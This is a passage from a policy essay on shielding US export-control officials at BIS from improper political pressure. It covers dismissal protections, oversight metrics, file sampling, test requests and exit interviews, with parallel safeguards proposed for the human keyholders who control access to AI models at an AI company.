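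There is better evidence that political control of jobs harms performance. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared Brazilian towns where the governing party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. Where it lost, the new party replaced more school staff, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, found that American federal programmes run by political appointees got lower management grades than those run by career officials, partly because the appointees had less experience of the agency and left sooner.

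Neither study isolates the effect of tenure. They suggest that a bureau loses competence when its experienced staff leave, and a president can cause them to leave without dismissing any of them.

### The case for making dismissal easier

Strong tenure also protects people who do their jobs badly. OPM argues in the preamble to its final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), that removal restrictions have gone too far and let officials obstruct an elected president. Only about two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter think they could remove a seriously poor performer. The health department, with 90,000 employees, removed 16 tenured staff for poor performance in three years, or about one in 17,000 a year. That is very few, even though some poor performers may have resigned before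 they could be removed.

Making staff easier to dismiss can increase their effort. In 2004 Chicago let school principals dismiss teachers in their first few years without the usual hearings. In *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, Brian Jacob (2013) found that teachers' absences fell by about 10 percent. The principals wanted their teachers in class, but a superior who wants a smuggling case dropped can use the same power to make staff work less on it.

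OPM also argues from history that a merit system does not need modern tenure. When Congress created the merit system in 1883, it restricted political hiring but left most dismissals to the president. Outside appeals began only in 1944, and only for veterans. The argument depends on hiring staying neutral, which is in some doubt. More than 70,000 federal job advertisements asked applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders, until a judge blocked the question in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*.

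Finer makes the strongest argument for changing the rules, which is that officials should answer to elected leaders. A supervisor can do little to hold a licensing officer to the new H200 policy if removing the officer for ignoring it takes a year. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, says the new category is for people who won't carry out lawful directives. But the order does not limit dismissals to that reason, and an analyst dismissed just after being told to drop a company from a proposal has no way to test whether it was the real reason.

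Reinsch argues from his time at BIS that leaders get more of what they want by working with career staff, who mostly try to do what their superiors ask. Under leaders who distrust them, he writes, the under secretary reviews every licence application, staff are not allowed to keep up contacts with industry, and licences are delayed. In a survey by CSIS, the think tank where he worked, more than half of semiconductor respondents reported average waits of over 180 days for a licence, against a legal limit of 90.

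Reinsch is a critic of the current leadership, which may regard some of these changes as necessary for security. But his argument doesn't depend on whether the staff or the president are right about China, because an administration that wants to sell more chips also suffers when licences take six months. His argument gives less support for protecting staff from dismissal, since a leader could trust career staff and still want the power to remove the few who obstruct.

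### Fixed terms, stated causes and notice

A good design would let superiors remove staff who work badly or defy lawful orders, but make it hard to remove someone for applying the rules.

On their own, fixed terms are the weakest of the usual remedies. Harris was removed from the appeals board despite having a seven-year term. Without a limit on dismissal, a term mostly just sets the date of the next dispute over the post. It does help in one respect, because an official who expects to stay four years has less need to please whoever would otherwise decide on renewal each year. The term should therefore not be renewable.

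Listing the permitted grounds for dismissal in law gives staff more protection, and courts still seem willing to let Congress do this for staff below the top. For export investigators and government evaluators, the law could list three grounds: persistently poor work against written standards, misconduct, and refusal of a lawful order that a superior has signed. The third would let BIS remove an officer who ignores the new H200 policy, but a superior who gave an order only by phone could not use it. An independent judge should have to rule on each dismissal within about 60 days, since the Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that removing a poor performer usually took six months to a year.

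Requiring notice to a legislature takes little power from an elected leader, who can still dismiss staff. It would not have kept Collin Burns at CAISI, but the White House would have had to give Congress a reason for removing him within days. The dismissal of the inspectors general shows that a notice rule fails if breaking it has no consequence. The law should make a dismissal void until 30 days after Congress and the inspector general receive the reasons, and let the officer keep their salary and case files until then. It should also cover resignations made under pressure. Any senior official who resigns could have a confidential interview with the inspector general, who would tell Congress if several described the same pressure.

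People who write policy need different job protections from people who establish facts. A new under secretary should be able to choose who drafts export rules, but an analyst who is replaced could have a right to return to an ordinary career job at the same grade, so that analysts can give unwelcome advice without losing their careers.

An AI company could put similar terms into a keyholder's contract: a two-year appointment, a short list of permitted causes for dismissal, and no dismissal until a board committee has seen the reasons. It could also promise a year's salary to any keyholder it dismisses without one of those causes. The chief executive could still dismiss a keyholder without such a cause, but would have to explain the payment to the board.

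## Checking whether staff are still applying the rules

Dismissing someone leaves a record, but outsiders often can't tell when an export officer lets a smuggling case lapse. The officer issues no decision, the company pays no fine, and nobody outside the office knows of any deadline that has passed.

### Why a dropped case is hard to see

Outsiders learn about many official failures because somebody complains. An exporter whose licence is late will write to its senator and report the delay in surveys. But when an officer drops a smuggling case under pressure from a superior, everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet. The smuggler benefits, the superior wanted the case dropped, and the officer would have to admit to going along.

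Even other departments may learn only by chance that BIS has removed licence conditions the departments had agreed on. Defense Department officials told GAO about seven such licences, which they had noticed only because they looked up old licences as precedents while reviewing new applications. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven, because the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had given or did not apply to the transaction. BIS may well have been right, but the other departments had no chance to disagree.

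These departments also can't easily see all of BIS's records, because BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few of their staff can open. Energy officials did not always know that a report existed, and some reviewers had recommended denying an application just to force a meeting at which BIS would share more. Staff departures from BIS also make past practice harder to check. BIS could not tell GAO whether anyone had used its 2016 staffing plan after 2017, because the people who had worked on it had left.

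### Measures an overseer can follow

A congressional committee or an inspector general can't read every file, but can follow a few figures over time.

| Measure | Possible sign of pressure | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened, closed and referred | Officers open fewer, close more without reasons, or take more to the FBI | Weaker leads, thin evidence or routine criminal referrals |
| Time to decision | Files wait for one superior | Harder applications, a government shutdown or slow replies from applicants |
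| Entity List additions | The chair holds proposals back | Trade talks or fewer good candidates |
| End-use checks cancelled | A superior is shielding a company | The host government refuses, or the goods never shipped |
| Vacancies | Leaders leave awkward posts empty | Congress has just funded new posts |
| Turnover | Objectors are leaving | Retirements or better pay elsewhere |

When one of these figures changes, an overseer should ask who decided on the change and where they recorded the reason. The overseer should also choose the measures and the base year in advance, so that neither officials nor their critics can pick the comparison that suits them.

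BIS reports only totals to Congress, and cancelling five checks on a single importer would lower the yearly total by just 0.3 percent. BIS publishes the number of checks it completes but not the number it cancels. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had to go through the case system to find the 23 checks that had never taken place. Overseers therefore need figures for each company and country.

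Published figures on checks should also include the results. The State Department runs its own end-use checks on defence exports and reports how many were unfavourable. In fiscal year 2025 this was less than a third of the cases it closed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. BIS's annual report gives the number of checks but not their ratings. If it included them, a sudden fall in unfavourable ratings in a country known for smuggling would be worth investigating, because it could mean that staff had become more lenient or that exporters there had become more careful.

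Averages can mislead because they usually cover only finished work. If BIS decides 90 applications in 30 days each and leaves ten untouched for a year, its average processing time is still 30 days, because the ten don't count until BIS decides them. A House bill, H.R. 8289, would address this for some exports by requiring quarterly counts of applications at each stage, including those on hold, along with median and average times, according to Congress Docket. The counts should also show how often BIS paused the legal deadline. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* notes that BIS may do this while waiting for an applicant to answer a question, so an official who wanted to delay an application could keep asking questions.

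A missing report is also a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security must report to Congress by 31 December each year on the fiscal year that ended in September. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, was still asking for the report on fiscal year 2024, about 19 months after it was due.

### Penalties rise while the Entity List stands still

Leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and their critics both cite true figures about 2025 and 2026. The leaders usually start with penalties, which BIS says totaled $324 million in calendar year 2025 ($108 million civil and $216 million criminal), up from $16 million in 2024. Totals in other accounts can differ because BIS also reports by fiscal year. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, its criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution came to about $171 million.

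Civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to about $108 million in 2025, but the 2024 total was low. The 2025 total was well below that of 2023, when BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, the agency's largest stand-alone penalty. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total. All other civil penalties that year came to about $13 million, not far above the total for 2024.

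Kessler testified that by July 2026 civil penalties were already double the 2025 amount. Two settlements explain the increase. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February to pay $252 million, and the German company Bosch agreed in June to pay $36 million. BIS ranks the Applied Materials settlement as its second largest.

Most penalties are for conduct from years earlier. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that Bosch broke a rule that dated from 2020, when its compliance team was too small to deal with it. BIS's only antiboycott settlement of 2025 concerned events in 2019. In February 2026 BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, asked Congress for more time to bring cases, according to Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027*. A large penalty in 2026 is therefore good evidence that officers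 did their jobs some years ago. It also shows that the present leaders let them finish, but it is weak evidence of how staff are handling new cases.

Figures on current shipments show that end-use checks have risen, but other enforcement actions may have fallen. End-use checks rose from 1,509 in 2023 to 1,840 in fiscal year 2025. That year BIS also issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232, for a total of about 1,500 actions including convictions and civil cases. GAO reports 1,846 similar actions in 2023, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same things.

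Critics can point to the drop in additions to the Entity List. BIS added 465 entities in 2023. It says it added 142 in 2025, which seems to leave out those added in the last days of the Biden administration, and it then stopped adding entities.

According to the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added nothing to the Entity List for 411 days, or about thirteen and a half months, though some accounts give a different length. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries, effective 8 October 2025. The next additions were Megaspeed and six related companies, in a rule that BIS filed on 23 November 2026, The Straits Times reported. During the gap, in November 2025, BIS removed one Chinese entity from the list.

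Warren (2026) put the gap at more than nine months, which was correct when she wrote in July. One of her questions mentions four additions in 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since elsewhere in the letter she gives four as the number of Federal Register updates.

The most likely reason for the gap is diplomatic. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A president may decide to do that, but BIS published no such decision.

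After the trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A Federal Register notice gave the dates of the one-year suspension, so exporters and members of Congress knew what had changed and could object. But they had to learn from anonymous sources that the government was also holding back more than 100 listings.

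### Slower licences and fewer licensing staff

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. Warren compares 2025 with 2023, while BIS compares it with 2024. Nearly all of the slowdown came before Trump returned to office. The number of applications processed fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025, from 37,943 to roughly 30,500.

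Some of that fall has innocent causes. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that companies submitted 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, and that the government shut down for 43 days. But Bloomberg's report, carried by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, also says licensing officers were told in early 2025 to suspend all processing, and that the suspension lasted for months. Bloomberg's reporters saw photographs of an officer's written procedures that supported this.

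At a staff meeting in February 2026, Kessler reportedly insisted that there was no pause and that the statistics showed no change, and some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with the bureau called that account false. An average of 62 days can't show whether there was a pause, because it leaves out undecided applications. Kessler also reportedly has software that lets him block any licence. If so, an overseer should ask for its log, which could show what he held, for how long and whether he gave a reason.

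Companies that apply for licences can also report whether staff follow the rules. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 30 percent of respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies. These companies are hardly neutral, because they want faster licences, but they presumably want them from every agency. The difference between the two figures is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

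Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 staff in BIS's licensing and rulemaking unit had left, measured against a staffing figure published about two years earlier, in March 2024. At the usual federal rate of eight or nine departures per hundred staff each year, about 16 percent would have left in that time. If most left within a single year, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, the rate that year was about twice the usual one.

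The departures of senior staff are more worrying. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, and nine of the senior officials who left had been at the bureau for a decade or more. BIS as a whole shrank by 101 employees, or 19 percent. The person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. That may be true of some, but an official who resisted an improper order would also look disgruntled to the superior who gave it.

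BIS has asked for many more people, although sources disagree on how many. The request would bring the bureau to a total of 1,077 posts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement* wrongly describes all 1,077 as additional. Kessler's testimony gives the increases as 370 posts in enforcement and 38 in licensing. The 370 consist of 290 agents, 57 people to develop leads and help prosecute cases, and 23 support specialists, whom Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) includes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) made a separate request the year before, for 226 new enforcement posts.

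None of these figures can confirm or rule out the reported interference in individual cases. For that, someone has to read the files.

### Drawing a sample of closed cases

Suppose an enforcement office closed 60 cases last year, six of them improperly. An outside reviewer draws ten files at random and can recognise an improper closure from the file. The chance that all ten cases were closed properly is 54/60 × 53/59 × ... × 45/51, or about 0.32, so the reviewer has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one improper closure. With 20 files, the chance rises to 92 percent.

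Those odds depend on complete files and an honest list, as the table shows.

| Situation | Chance of finding at least one with 10 files | With 20 files |
|---|---|---|
| Six improper closures, all on the list | 68% | 92% |
| Three of the six are missing from the list | 45% | 73% |
| All six are on the list, but the reviewer recognises only half of those drawn | 41% | 67% |
| Only one improper closure, which is on the list | 17% | 33% |
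| All six are missing from the list | 0% | 0% |

To recognise an improper closure, the reviewer needs to see the original lead, the officer's recommendation, messages between the officer and any superiors, records of contact with the company, and who closed the case and why. If the file contains only "insufficient evidence", the reviewer can't tell an honest closure from a favour.

The office should not be the only source of the list. If software numbers each lead when it arrives, a gap in the numbers will reveal a missing file. The reviewer can also start with tips that other agencies sent to BIS, or with suspicious shipments in trade records, and ask what the office did about each. A missing file should count as a failure until someone explains it, because otherwise anyone with something to hide would be better off losing the file than falsifying it.

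The reviewer should also sample stalled cases, such as Megaspeed's. Random sampling is poor at finding a single favour, as the fourth row of the table shows, so the reviewer should read every file on any company whose representatives met or telephoned the office's leaders, and sample the rest at random.

### Testing staff with false requests and planted cases

A rehearsal, in which someone makes an improper request as a test, can reveal a weakness earlier than a review of old files, which finds pressure only after staff have given in to it.

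Government investigators have used this method on licensing offices. In 2007, GAO staff invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission granted it within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much they could buy. They withdrew a second application, in Maryland, after officials there said they would visit. The commission later tightened its checks. In tests reported in 2016, GAO applied through three fake companies and obtained one licence. In 2009, GAO also bought sensitive military and dual-use parts through a front company and posted dummy versions abroad without being stopped.

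Those tests measured whether staff were careful, which is easier to rehearse than resisting a boss. To test a keyholder at an AI company, a board committee could ask a real executive to demand an unfiltered model for a named customer by the end of the day, with no change in policy. The keyholder passes by refusing or by asking for the missing approval. The committee must first make sure that approving the request would not actually give anyone access. It should also mix in legitimate urgent requests, because otherwise a keyholder who refuses everything would pass every test.

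Refusing every improper request in a few rehearsals is limited evidence that staff would refuse a real one. If keyholders refuse 20 improper requests in a row, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because a group that gives in that often would refuse all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real pressure is also harder to resist than a rehearsal, since an executive who really wants something will ask again and may threaten people's jobs. Rehearsals are useful whatever the results, because once staff know that any odd request may be a test, they can refuse one without accusing their boss of anything.

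The committee can test auditors in a similar way, by planting flaws in the models they examine and having a manager ask for a softer conclusion. An inspector general could test export officers by placing an invented importer with suspicious shipping records among their real leads. If an officer opens that lead, someone posing as the importer's lawyer could call a senior official. If the case stalls after the call, the inspector general can find out who stalled it.

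Airports already plant cases by adding false images of weapons to X-ray screens, partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Planted cases may keep officers alert, but missing rare cases is a different problem from giving in to pressure. A planted case also takes time from overworked agents, so the inspector general should end it before anyone books a flight to investigate, and keep a sealed record of it to keep the invented importer off real watch lists.

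Tests can also damage trust. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus to test whether they would fall for a fraudulent message. About 500 did, and after a public outcry the company apologised. Criminals do send such messages, so the test was realistic, but employees had good reason to feel mocked. The damage could go further in an enforcement office, where cautious officers keep applying a rule partly because they trust their colleagues to do the same.

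An office can limit the harm from testing its staff by telling them in advance that tests will happen, explaining each test within a day, and reporting results for the team without punishing individuals. It should never use pay or a threat of dismissal as bait, even though leaving these out makes the test less realistic.

### Interviewing people after they leave

Staff can speak more freely after they have left, but they often hold back in exit interviews. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons that employees gave when they left with what the same people said 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38 to 12 percent, while the share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4 to 24 percent. Some may have become more bitter with time, but many had probably held back at first because they wanted a good reference.

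If the inspector general interviews senior officials who resign from BIS, the office should also interview junior staff who leave, and speak to both groups again after a year or so. An AI company could have a board committee's lawyer interview its own departing staff in the same way. The interviewer should ask about specific events, such as whether anyone told the person to leave a case alone or change a finding, and which file would show it. The roughly 40 people who left BIS's licensing unit could have answered such questions.

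In a small office, superiors could easily guess who had made an accusation. The interviewer can reduce that risk by withholding names and using what people say to choose which files to pull. If two former officers separately mention the same importer, the reviewer can add that importer's files to the next sample without saying why.
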